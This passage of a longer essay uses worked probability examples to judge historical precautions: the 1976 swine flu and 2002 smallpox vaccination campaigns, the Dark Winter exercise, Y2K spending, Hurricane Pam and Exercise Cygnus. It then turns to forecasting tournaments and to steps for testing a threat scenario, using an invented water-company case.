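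For that to happen, the virus would have had to spread widely and also be about as deadly as in 1918. If the chance of spread was 2%, and the chance that a spreading virus would be that deadly was also 2%, the chance of both was

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

If both chances were 20%, their product would be 4%, or 1 in 25. Expected deaths from such a disaster would be 400 in the first case and 40,000 in the second. Debating the figures openly would have been very useful.

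Memories of 1918 seem to have replaced that argument. When an official described the danger at Mathews's staff meeting, people began telling stories about the earlier pandemic. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible accounts of it from his father, a doctor. Mathews sent colleagues a new history of the pandemic and gave a copy to President Ford.

Mathews also asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official told him the probability was unknown. He later explained to Neustadt and Fineberg that it had to be greater than zero, and "that's enough for action if you know in time". Under the rule above, a probability greater than zero isn't enough unless the action costs almost nothing. Mathews's reasoning sounds like probability neglect, but he also had a political reason. He didn't think a government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had done nothing because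 the chance was only 2% or 5%.

#### One decision instead of two

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs, and they needed a decision within about two weeks to have enough vaccine by autumn. The government therefore had to decide in March whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to give it to people.

At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health researcher at the University of Washington, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, according to a New York Times reporter who was there. Nobody answered him. A full answer would have given the campaign an indicator of growing danger, such as a second outbreak.

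In his memo, Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and combined manufacture and mass vaccination in a single proposal. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled thinking there was no reason to decide twice. On 24 March, Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for every American.

CDC staff had a serious argument against stockpiling the vaccine. It took two weeks to work, while flu made people ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. If the staff were right, starting vaccination late would have prevented very little, as in the last row of the table.

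Alexander was more hopeful. He thought if flu reached Denver, there would still be time to vaccinate Seattle, because an outbreak would make everybody move quickly. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the armed forces how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks. No one followed up, although the answer could have helped settle the question.

#### Was the decision premature?

Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in two and a half months. On 16 December, the government suspended the campaign because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases. If one patient in 20 died, which is fairly typical of the disease, the vaccine killed about 20 people, and the swine flu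 pandemic it was meant to protect against never occurred.

Officials knew none of this in March. Suppose that there was a 5% chance of a pandemic that would kill 70,000 Americans, a common estimate for the pandemic of 1957, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. The expected number of lives saved was

0.05 × 70,000 × 0.5 = 1,750.

At $135 million, that is about $77,000 for each life, so paying for the vaccine was a reasonable bet.

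Stockpiling the vaccine would not have saved much money, because Sencer expected the vaccine itself to account for $100 million of the campaign's $134 million cost. The better reason to wait was medical. Alexander thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially when treating 200 million people.

If all 213 million Americans had received the vaccine, the same rate of side effects would have meant about 2,100 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and about 100 deaths. By October, winter in the southern hemisphere had passed without a swine flu epidemic, so a pandemic had become less likely. On the assumptions above, once its probability fell below

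100 ÷ (70,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.3%,

vaccinating everyone would be expected to kill more people than it saved.

Officials couldn't have done this calculation in 1976 because they didn't know the vaccine could cause the syndrome. But they could have foreseen that a side effect too rare to show up in small trials might appear once millions of people were vaccinated. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, nobody warned Ford about serious side effects, although there were signs for anyone who looked hard enough.

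Making the vaccine was therefore probably timely, but committing in March to give it to everyone was premature. Neustadt and Fineberg reached much the same conclusion, listing among the programme's faults a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

The campaign also left the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, with an awkward choice. In late January 1977, A/Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The available vaccine against it was combined with the swine flu vaccine, which the government had suspended. Califano eventually released the combined vaccine because A/Victoria was a greater danger to old and sick people than the side effects.

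#### Who wanted the campaign?

The public had not demanded vaccination. Newspapers and television mentioned the 1918 virus in February and then dropped the story for about a month. Officials worried about later criticism. One of them warned Sencer that, if there was a pandemic, critics would say the government had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". This was unlike an availability cascade, in which public alarm builds and politicians respond to it.

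Ford was running for re-election, and some journalists suspected that he wanted to look decisive. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign of this. His aides had told him that he would probably suffer politically whether or not the pandemic came. Ford later defended the decision, saying he would always rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it".

The campaign also vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign, and it set up a better system for detecting illness, which detected the side effect. For these reasons, Neustadt and Fineberg thought the campaign might go down as a qualified success.

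Much of their evidence comes from interviews after the campaign had failed, when people may have remembered more doubts than they really had. But on the evening of Ford's announcement, CBS reported that some doctors and public health officials already thought the programme premature and were afraid to say so in public.

### The Dark Winter exercise

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland for an exercise called Dark Winter. They played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players learned that someone had released smallpox in Oklahoma City and that there were also cases in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

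Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. Vaccination drove the disease out of one country after another, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The United States and Russia officially kept samples of the virus, and American officials feared that other countries had secret ones. Most younger Americans had never had the vaccine.

Dark Winter assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people, that each of them infected ten others, and that the government had 12 million doses of vaccine. The players soon began to run out of vaccine, and states argued with the federal government over who should get the rest. By the end of the exercise, 16,000 people were ill. Dark Winter projected that a fourth round of infections could bring the total to three million cases and one million deaths if nothing slowed the disease.

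#### How fast does smallpox spread?

The size of the imaginary disaster depends heavily on the assumption that each patient infects ten others. Three further rounds of infection at that rate give

3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3 million

new cases in the last round. If each patient infected five others, the last round would have 375,000 cases, and if each infected two, it would have 24,000.

Several researchers thought ten was too high. Later in 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that each patient would infect roughly four to six others in a modern population before control measures. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC found that in most past outbreaks, patients had infected fewer than two others on average, although many of those outbreaks were in populations with some immunity.

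The designers defended their figure with records of outbreaks that travellers had started in Europe, where the disease spread most easily in winter. In Yugoslavia in 1972, doctors failed to recognise the first cases. One man infected 11 other people, and one of those infected 38.

The Yugoslav case shows that an unnoticed outbreak can grow very quickly, so ten was a defensible assumption for the first round. It is much less convincing for later rounds, when doctors know what to look for and can isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. In Yugoslavia, mass vaccination and quarantine ended the outbreak after 175 cases. The figure of one million deaths is therefore a poor forecast, though it is useful as a warning about doing nothing.

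#### Did the exercise change policy?

Influential people heard about Dark Winter soon afterwards. Nunn and other participants described it to a congressional committee in July 2001. Randall Larsen, one of the designers, later wrote that he had briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on 20 September, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

Cheney went on to favour vaccinating many people in advance, according to press reports cited in *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. He reportedly doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough once an outbreak had begun. That was one of the main problems in Dark Winter, so the exercise may have influenced him.

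But it can't have been the only cause. The government had been concerned about smallpox since at least the late 1990s, when President Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about a biological attack on New York, and asked officials whether such an attack was possible. His administration ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000. In June 2001, the month of Dark Winter, the CDC's advisers still considered the risk of an attack too low to justify vaccinating more than a few laboratory workers.

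After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the health department's budget for preparing for biological attacks rose from $305 million to $2.98 billion in a year. The government also ordered enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. When President George W. Bush announced the vaccination campaign in December 2002, he said the government was evaluating "old threats in a new light" because of September 11, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Smallpox and Smallpox Control in the Historical Context*.

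The Institute of Medicine doesn't mention Dark Winter in its chapter on where the policy came from, and says little is known about how the most senior officials reached their decision. The most likely explanation is that real attacks made officials afraid of terrorism, while the exercise gave some of them a detailed idea of what a smallpox attack would be like.

### The smallpox vaccination campaign

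In June 2002, the CDC's advisers recommended vaccinating only special teams who would deal with the first smallpox cases. Their chairman suggested a limit of about 20,000 people. In July, the New York Times reported that the government was planning to vaccinate half a million.

War with Iraq was becoming more likely, and American officials suspected that Iraq had smallpox. In October, the CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, explained the larger number partly by saying that the country was "considering war on our enemies". The advisers raised their own figure to about 500,000 that month. They said smallpox patients would go to the nearest emergency department, so each of about 5,100 hospitals needed a team of around 100.

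This was a good practical reason, but it came three months after the government's plan had appeared in the press. Paul Offit, the one adviser who voted against the new figure, felt that "the course was already set".

Bush announced the policy on 13 December and said that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. The armed forces began vaccinating an estimated 500,000 troops and other personnel the same day, and vaccination was compulsory for many of them. The civilian campaign was voluntary. The government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to ten million health workers, police officers and firefighters, and finally any member of the public who insisted.

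#### Why so few people volunteered

Civilian smallpox vaccinations began on 24 January 2003. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), only 1,000 people were vaccinated in the first two weeks, followed by 3,000 to 5,000 a week. Relias Media's *Wise or ill-advised?* reported that the campaign had almost stopped by summer, with some 38,000 health workers vaccinated. The total was still below 40,000 at the end of 2004, less than 8% of the original goal.

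In late March, officials learned that two civilian women and a man in the military programme had died of heart attacks after being vaccinated. All three had a history of heart disease or were at higher risk of it. The Institute of Medicine reports that a later study found no more such deaths than expected among that many people, so the vaccine probably didn't cause them.

Inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it was a more serious concern. By 21 March, the armed forces had found ten cases, and the Defense Department concluded that the vaccine was the likely cause. The evidence was less clear for civilians, but the CDC eventually counted 21 suspected or probable cases among about 37,900 people, or one in 1,800. PBS (2003) reported that doctors had probably missed many such cases in the 1960s because they lacked modern tests. It also reported that side effects in the military programme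 were generally less common than before 1972.

The campaign was already far behind when these heart problems became public, so they can't explain its slow start. Many health workers had said they were willing to be vaccinated, but they knew the vaccine had risks and had heard little evidence of an attack. At first there was no adequate plan to compensate anyone the vaccine injured. Some hospitals feared that vaccinated staff would infect vulnerable patients, because the vaccine contains a live virus. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* adds that the government never properly explained why it had chosen to vaccinate half a million people or why it was in such a hurry.

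#### What the campaign cost and achieved

The smallpox campaign took money and staff away from other work. In March 2003, 79% of local health agencies in one survey said it had harmed their preparations for other biological attacks. Some agencies delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one county had to deal with a tuberculosis outbreak while its staff were busy with the campaign. Agencies with complaints may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the Institute of Medicine heard similar accounts from several other sources.

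The Institute of Medicine found that no one had systematically assessed how much better prepared the country was. But it credited the campaign with improving general readiness for sudden outbreaks, such as SARS and the 2003 monkeypox outbreak in the American Midwest. Monkeypox is related to smallpox, so some of the training was directly useful. Health departments might have gained much of this benefit from planning and training, without vaccinating so many people.

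#### Was it too early?

The answer differs for the three phases. In the past, the smallpox vaccine had killed about one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. Vaccinating 500,000 health workers could therefore be expected to cause about one death at most. Suppose that an attack would kill 10,000 people and that having vaccinated teams ready would save 1% of them, or 100 lives. The first phase would then save more lives than it cost if the chance of an attack was above

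1 ÷ 100 = 1%.

The figures for the attack are invented, but they show that the first phase could be reasonable even if an attack was unlikely. Counting the harm to other health services would raise the probability of attack needed to justify that phase, perhaps by a lot.

Vaccinating 200 million members of the public would have killed perhaps 200 to 400 people, although careful screening could have lowered the number. Waiting was also safer with smallpox than with flu. Smallpox usually takes more than a week to make people ill, and the vaccine can prevent the disease or make it milder if given within three or four days of exposure. The government had already taken the cheap first step of storing enough vaccine, so it could still vaccinate quickly after an attack.

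Supporters of wider vaccination doubted that this would work. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* argued that even a local attack could kill a million or more people, and that voluntary vaccination beforehand would slow the disease. Others thought people should not have to rely on the government to deliver vaccine during a crisis. After the Iraq war, Bicknell and Bloem, in *Smallpox and Bioterrorism*, still considered the president's plan sound and regretted that it had not come closer to vaccinating ten million emergency and health workers.

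In the first wave of a secret attack, people who didn't know they had been exposed would not seek the vaccine in time, and unvaccinated hospital staff might catch the disease from them. This supports vaccinating some health workers in advance. It is a much weaker reason to vaccinate the public, because there was no sign of an attack and most people could wait for one before being vaccinated. On the evidence available in 2002, a programme for the whole public would have been premature.

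The smallpox vaccination campaign had phases, but it wasn't a staged commitment, because the next phase could begin without any agreed sign of danger. The Institute of Medicine asked for a pause after the first phase, and in June 2003 the CDC's advisers recommended stopping once the response teams had been vaccinated, but the CDC said it would continue. Nobody publicly revised the estimate of the threat, even after American inspectors found no evidence of smallpox in Iraq.

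One university hospital system planned more carefully. It prepared to vaccinate its staff but decided to begin only if a case of smallpox appeared anywhere in the world, if the government provided information about a serious risk, or if someone found the virus outside the two approved laboratories. It could then have started without another long debate. The plan would still have been too slow if the system's own city had been the first target.

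#### Did the public ask for the vaccine?

Officials led this campaign too, but some people wanted wider access. Several governors and members of Congress argued that citizens should be free to choose the vaccine. In a national poll by Robert Blendon and colleagues in late 2002, about three in five Americans said they would get vaccinated if the government offered the vaccine as a precaution. But accepting an offer is easier than demanding one, and many of those people knew little about the disease or the vaccine's risks.

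About 500 people attended public meetings on smallpox vaccination that the CDC held in four cities in June 2002. They generally opposed vaccinating the public before a case or an attack. They had chosen to come, and many were health professionals, so they don't represent the whole country. But they had heard about the risks and benefits before giving their opinions.

Health workers had the most influence on the outcome, because the civilian campaign depended on volunteers. Some newspapers criticised those who refused, and some doctors said people had called them unpatriotic, but few changed their minds. In August 2004, the civilian programme vaccinated only five people in the whole country.

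## How can a wasted precaution be told from one that worked?

Suppose officials predict a disaster, spend heavily to prevent it, and nothing happens. Critics will say the warning was a false alarm, and officials will say the spending worked. The outcome fits both explanations, so it does very little to show which is right.

Suppose that you think a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the precautions have a 90% chance of preventing the disaster. If it is imaginary, nothing will happen anyway. After a quiet year, the probability that the danger was real is

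(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

You have learned almost nothing. Now suppose that a neighbouring country took no precautions and also had a quiet year. If the danger was real, the neighbour had only a 10% chance of escaping it, so the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 8%.

This comparison works only if the neighbour took no precautions and was just as exposed to the danger. Much of the argument about the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) is about whether any such neighbour existed.

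### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a program that worked out ages by subtraction would calculate that someone born in 1960 was 00 − 60 = −60 years old. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that computer storage was expensive in the 1960s and that programmers didn't expect their programs to last so long. Some mistakes appeared early, as in 1992, when a school in Minnesota invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

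Ordinary software faults occur at different times, but this one could make many systems fail at once. People imagined power cuts, dry taps and vanished bank records, with each failure causing others. Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

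Nobody knows exactly how much the world spent preparing for Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives about $100 billion for the United States and cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's work, said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000) that $200 billion was a more realistic worldwide figure.

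#### What went wrong in January 2000

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported Y2K faults but no serious disruption. Some shops charged customers' credit cards twice, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. The committee could not verify every report or confirm that Y2K had caused each fault. It also noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there.

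A few faults were more serious. According to Thomas, the Pentagon could not process data from its spy satellites for two and a half hours because of a mistake in its own Y2K repair. In Britain, a computer system serving nine hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong test results. Some women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. The mistake was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

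### Did the countries that did little get away with it?

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year. Yet there was no disaster in Italy, or in Eastern Europe, where many countries had done almost nothing. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

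Quiggin, an economist, therefore favoured repairing most systems only if they broke, an approach called "fix on failure". He accepted that a few critical systems, such as those that must run continuously, needed work in advance.

Italy had not ignored the problem, however. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, an organisation set up with the support of the United Nations and the World Bank. It divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, as a rough substitute for its number of computer systems:

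| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States that year, so it isn't an example of a country that did nothing. But the American government had been working on the problem since 1995, so the spending gap over the whole period was probably wider.

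#### Less dependence on computers

Koskinen pointed out that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used manual or analogue controls, which did not rely on dates. This is a good explanation for very poor countries, but Quiggin considers it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble if they relied on older machines and programs. However, a country that had computerised late might have had few old programs to repair.

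#### Borrowed repairs

Countries that started late could also use what others had learned. In 1996, experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and more later as programmers became scarce. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that the cost fell to a few cents per line because automated tools became very good at fixing code. Early testing had shown which equipment was safe. According to Koskinen, engineers spent about a year establishing that lifts would keep working, and after that nobody else needed to worry about them.

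Motorola helped more directly. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* reports that the company's $225 million Y2K budget paid for overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year. American spending was therefore part of the reason Italy had a quiet night.

Quiggin replies that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have borrowed too. That might have been good advice for Australia, but not every country could have followed it, because somebody had to develop the tools and test the lifts first. Koskinen thought the large banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999.

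#### Quiet repairs

Many Y2K faults occurred without the public hearing of them. Quiggin quotes an American government report that over 70% of companies surveyed had Y2K faults before the New Year. Companies had little reason to publicise these faults, and many fixed them quickly. Some countries also did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, or postponed the problem by setting their computers' clocks back.

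This evidence gives some support to both sides, because the fault was real and widespread but many organisations could repair it after something broke. The British hospital tests show the limits of waiting for a failure, since a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers may do harm for months before anyone notices.

### Evidence that can separate the two explanations

Unprepared small firms in rich countries are a better comparison group than whole countries, because they used the same kinds of computers as their neighbours who had prepared. Their experience is good evidence that a small firm could wait. But they still relied on banks, telephone companies and software suppliers that had made repairs, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if those companies had waited too.

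#### Faults found during repair

Engineers could test for Y2K faults by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car factory in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear power company tried it in 1998, the reactor's computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Defence Ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas, who collected these examples, had a professional interest in showing that Y2K work was necessary, because he had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, but the reactor shutdown is hard to dismiss as marketing.

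Examples like these don't show how common serious faults were, because we also need to know how many systems were tested. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 (10%) used dates. About 4% of those had a date problem, which is roughly three controllers, or 0.4% of all those tested. The rate was low, but Kraft said it would have to stop any affected process because it could not risk selling badly cooked food.

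The figures for embedded chips, which control equipment such as pumps and lifts, support the alarm much less. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested that 0.001% would. Koskinen estimated that there were 30 to 50 billion chips in the world. With 30 billion, a 2% failure rate would mean 600 million failures, and a 0.001% rate would mean 300,000. The forecast for the most frightening part of the scenario was therefore at least 2,000 times too high, and engineers knew this before the New Year.

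#### Near misses

A near miss can come close to an experiment when two sites have the same fault and only one is warned. At the end of 1996, a control program at an aluminium plant failed to allow for the extra day in a leap year, which shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same program, but its staff heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control. The case shows how much a warning helped with a date problem, although the fault was in leap-year handling rather than the two-digit year.

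#### Predictions recorded beforehand

A prediction can help distinguish a wasted precaution from one that worked only if we would expect different outcomes from the two. In September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center correctly forecast few serious disruptions, if any. But we would expect few disruptions in countries that had prepared, whether or not they had needed to.

Forecasts about unprepared countries are more useful. In 1998, the research firm Gartner predicted that 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared countries would have at least one failure in an essential system. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* gives forecasts of 33% for a group including Italy and Spain, 50% for one including Germany and Japan, and 66% for one including Russia and China. Gartner also expected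 such failures at two-thirds of organisations in health care and education, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*.

Nobody counted these failures afterwards, and Gartner expected only 10% of them to last more than three days, so many could have passed unnoticed. But if failures had been as common as Gartner predicted, we would expect much more trouble in Russia than in the United States, and we don't see it. This counts against the forecast, though work done in 1999 may explain some of the gap between the forecast and what happened.

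Quiggin also used Gartner's estimate that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. He knew of no critical failures in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But seeing no failures doesn't prove that none were likely. If we would expect three in 1999, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the record for 1999 doesn't rule out about six critical failures in 2000. Six failures would still be far from a collapse, which supports Quiggin. His argument is weaker for systems that would fail only on the day itself. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) also gives Gartner's figure for 1999 as 25%, not 35%.

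### How much of the Y2K money was wasted?

The repairs to large financial systems probably prevented serious trouble. These systems relied heavily on dates, and tests kept finding faults in them. Much of the checking of small firms' computers and embedded chips prevented very little, although some of the money spent on it paid for better computers and the first complete lists of what organisations owned.

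The market research firm IDC estimated overspending on Y2K at $70 billion, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about 22% of IDC's estimate of world spending. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. If IDC was right, the Y2K repairs worked but also wasted a large amount of money.

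Some of the waste could have been avoided only with knowledge that came late. Quiggin considers the evidence against the alarm decisive by mid-1999, but American organisations in one survey had already spent 61% of their Y2K budgets by October 1998. The Senate committee later judged the spending necessary, but it had urged people to act. Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, so he too had a reputation to defend. He found that neither the Australian nor the American government had afterwards compared the costs with the benefits.

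### Hurricane Pam

People who remember only false alarms may overlook the opposite error of ignoring a scenario that was right. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow hurricane with winds of 120 miles per hour pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, more than a million people left their homes, and over 60,000 died.

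Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It flooded about 80% of New Orleans, drove more than a million people from their homes along the Gulf Coast, and left tens of thousands stranded in the city. The Pam exercise had covered much of what rescuers would face, but not that most of the water would come through broken floodwalls rather than over them. Katrina killed about 1,400 to 1,800 people, depending on the count. That was far fewer than in the exercise, mainly because most residents left in time.

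After the exercise, a contractor drafted a plan for rescue, shelter and medical care, but important parts were unfinished when Katrina arrived. Officials knew that about 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car, but the exercise had dealt mainly with rescuing people after the storm, and nobody had settled who would supply enough buses and drivers. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), a Senate report, describes delays to follow-up meetings, one reportedly because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel.

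The delay had understandable causes. Soon after the exercise, four hurricanes hit Florida within six weeks. FEMA had also become part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. Thirteen months was far too little time to rebuild the floodwalls, but enough to arrange buses, which would have been useful in almost any large flood.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The official report, finished in 2017, concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It also warned that care homes might not be able to support all the patients hospitals would discharge to free up beds. The public could not read the report until 2020, when a newspaper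 published a leaked copy. The government later released it.

The report contained 22 detailed lessons. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020. Work had slowed partly because officials moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, which had its own official worst-case scenario. That scenario never happened, but planning for it improved stocks of medicine, which helped during the pandemic.

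Unlike COVID-19, the imaginary outbreak in Cygnus was flu. The exercise began several weeks into it, when the virus was already widespread, so it didn't test whether the country could contain a new disease. Even if Britain had acted on every lesson, it would still have had no plan for mass testing. But some of the work was useful, since officials drew on a draft law for a flu pandemic when they wrote emergency legislation in March 2020. In spring 2020, hospitals did discharge thousands of patients to care homes, many without a test. Researchers disagree about how many infections this caused, because staff and visitors also carried the virus in.

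### Judging a decision by its outcome

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would probably lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when told that the man had survived than when told that he had died, although the surgeon had the same information in both cases.

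The same bias affects how we judge Pam and Y2K. If Katrina had turned east and missed New Orleans, the buses would have been just as badly organised, but the Senate would not have held an inquiry. Suppose such a storm had a 1% chance of striking in any year, and a better plan would have saved 100 lives. The plan would save an average of one life a year, so delaying it for lack of $15,000 was a mistake whether or not the storm came. Similarly, officials who began repairing banks' computers in 1996 made a sound decision even if later discoveries made the work cheaper.

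Voters may encourage the bias. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although by their estimate each dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of later damage. An official who wants to be re-elected may therefore have little reason to pay for the buses.

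#### The cases we don't hear about

A good warning will often turn out to be a false alarm. Suppose there are 20 independent warnings, each of a danger with a 5% chance of happening. On average, 19 will come to nothing. If preparing for each costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100, preparing for all 20 costs $20 and prevents $100 in losses on average. Someone who looked only at the 19 false alarms would call the policy a waste, although it saves an average of $80 after costs.

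The missile gap and the campaigns against swine flu and smallpox are famous partly because the feared disaster never came. A warning that led people to prevent a disaster is much easier to forget, because nothing happened and the precaution may have become routine. If we looked only at famous false alarms, we would conclude that threat scenarios usually do harm.

Collecting only cases like Pam and Cygnus would bias us the other way. After almost any disaster, investigators can find somebody who predicted it, but they seldom count similar predictions that failed. A fair test would start with a list of scenarios written before anyone knew the results, such as every danger in a government's risk register for one year. Researchers would then record what officials did about each one, what that cost and what happened, including cases where officials did nothing and nothing went wrong.

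## How can decision makers test a scenario before relying on it?

Officials need to test a scenario before they spend money on it, because a year without incident afterwards proves very little. They can test it in seven steps. Nobody seems to have tested all seven steps together, and some have little evidence behind them.

An invented example shows how the steps work. In January 2027, the directors of a city's water company are about to receive a threat scenario. In the scenario, hackers break into the firm that supplies the company's pump software, stop the pumps during a heatwave, and leave the city without running water for three days.

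### What forecasting tournaments found

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for the same events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a large one on world politics, sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

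*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning group ran during the tournament. The group randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to get about 45 minutes of training or none. Probability training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and keep the probabilities of rival outcomes from adding up to more than 100%. In the first year, people with either kind of training forecast better than people with none, but probability training worked better.

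The group measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
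|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On yes-or-no questions, you would score about 0.39 if you always gave the correct answer a 56% chance, and about 0.19 if you gave it 69%.

The researchers put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, in teams of 12. These teams did far better than anyone else, but their members were already the best forecasters, so we can't tell how much working together helped them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so their success wasn't just luck. Accurate forecasters tended to be open-minded and to do well on tests of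 reasoning and political knowledge.

These results may not carry over to threat scenarios. The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while a scenario may concern something rare or decades away. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much more clear-cut than real situations, and that superforecasters are a tiny fraction of the people who volunteered. An official who asks whether AI will "get out of control" would have to define that phrase before anyone could score a forecast.

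### 1. Estimate the broad event before reading the story

Before they see the story, the five directors each write down how likely they think it is that at least 100,000 residents will lose running water for three days or more, from any cause, before 2030. Their answers are 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 10%, with a median of 5%. Someone who has already read the story should write the question, because the question has to cover the story's outcome without giving away the plot.

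The directors do this first because of the conjunction fallacy. After reading about the hackers, they can't easily recover the estimate they would have given otherwise. If they wrote that estimate down beforehand, they can see how much the story changed it and ask which new fact justifies the change.

No experiment seems to have tested this step on its own. At the transport workshops described earlier, experts seldom changed the judgements they had been most confident about, which suggests that a firm earlier view gives some protection. It could also keep people from correcting a mistaken view, so the directors should feel free to change their figure.

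### 2. Look up the base rate

The directors find records for 40 similar water companies over 20 years, which makes 800 company-years. Twelve outages were this bad, or 1.5% a year. The chance of at least one in three years is

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%.

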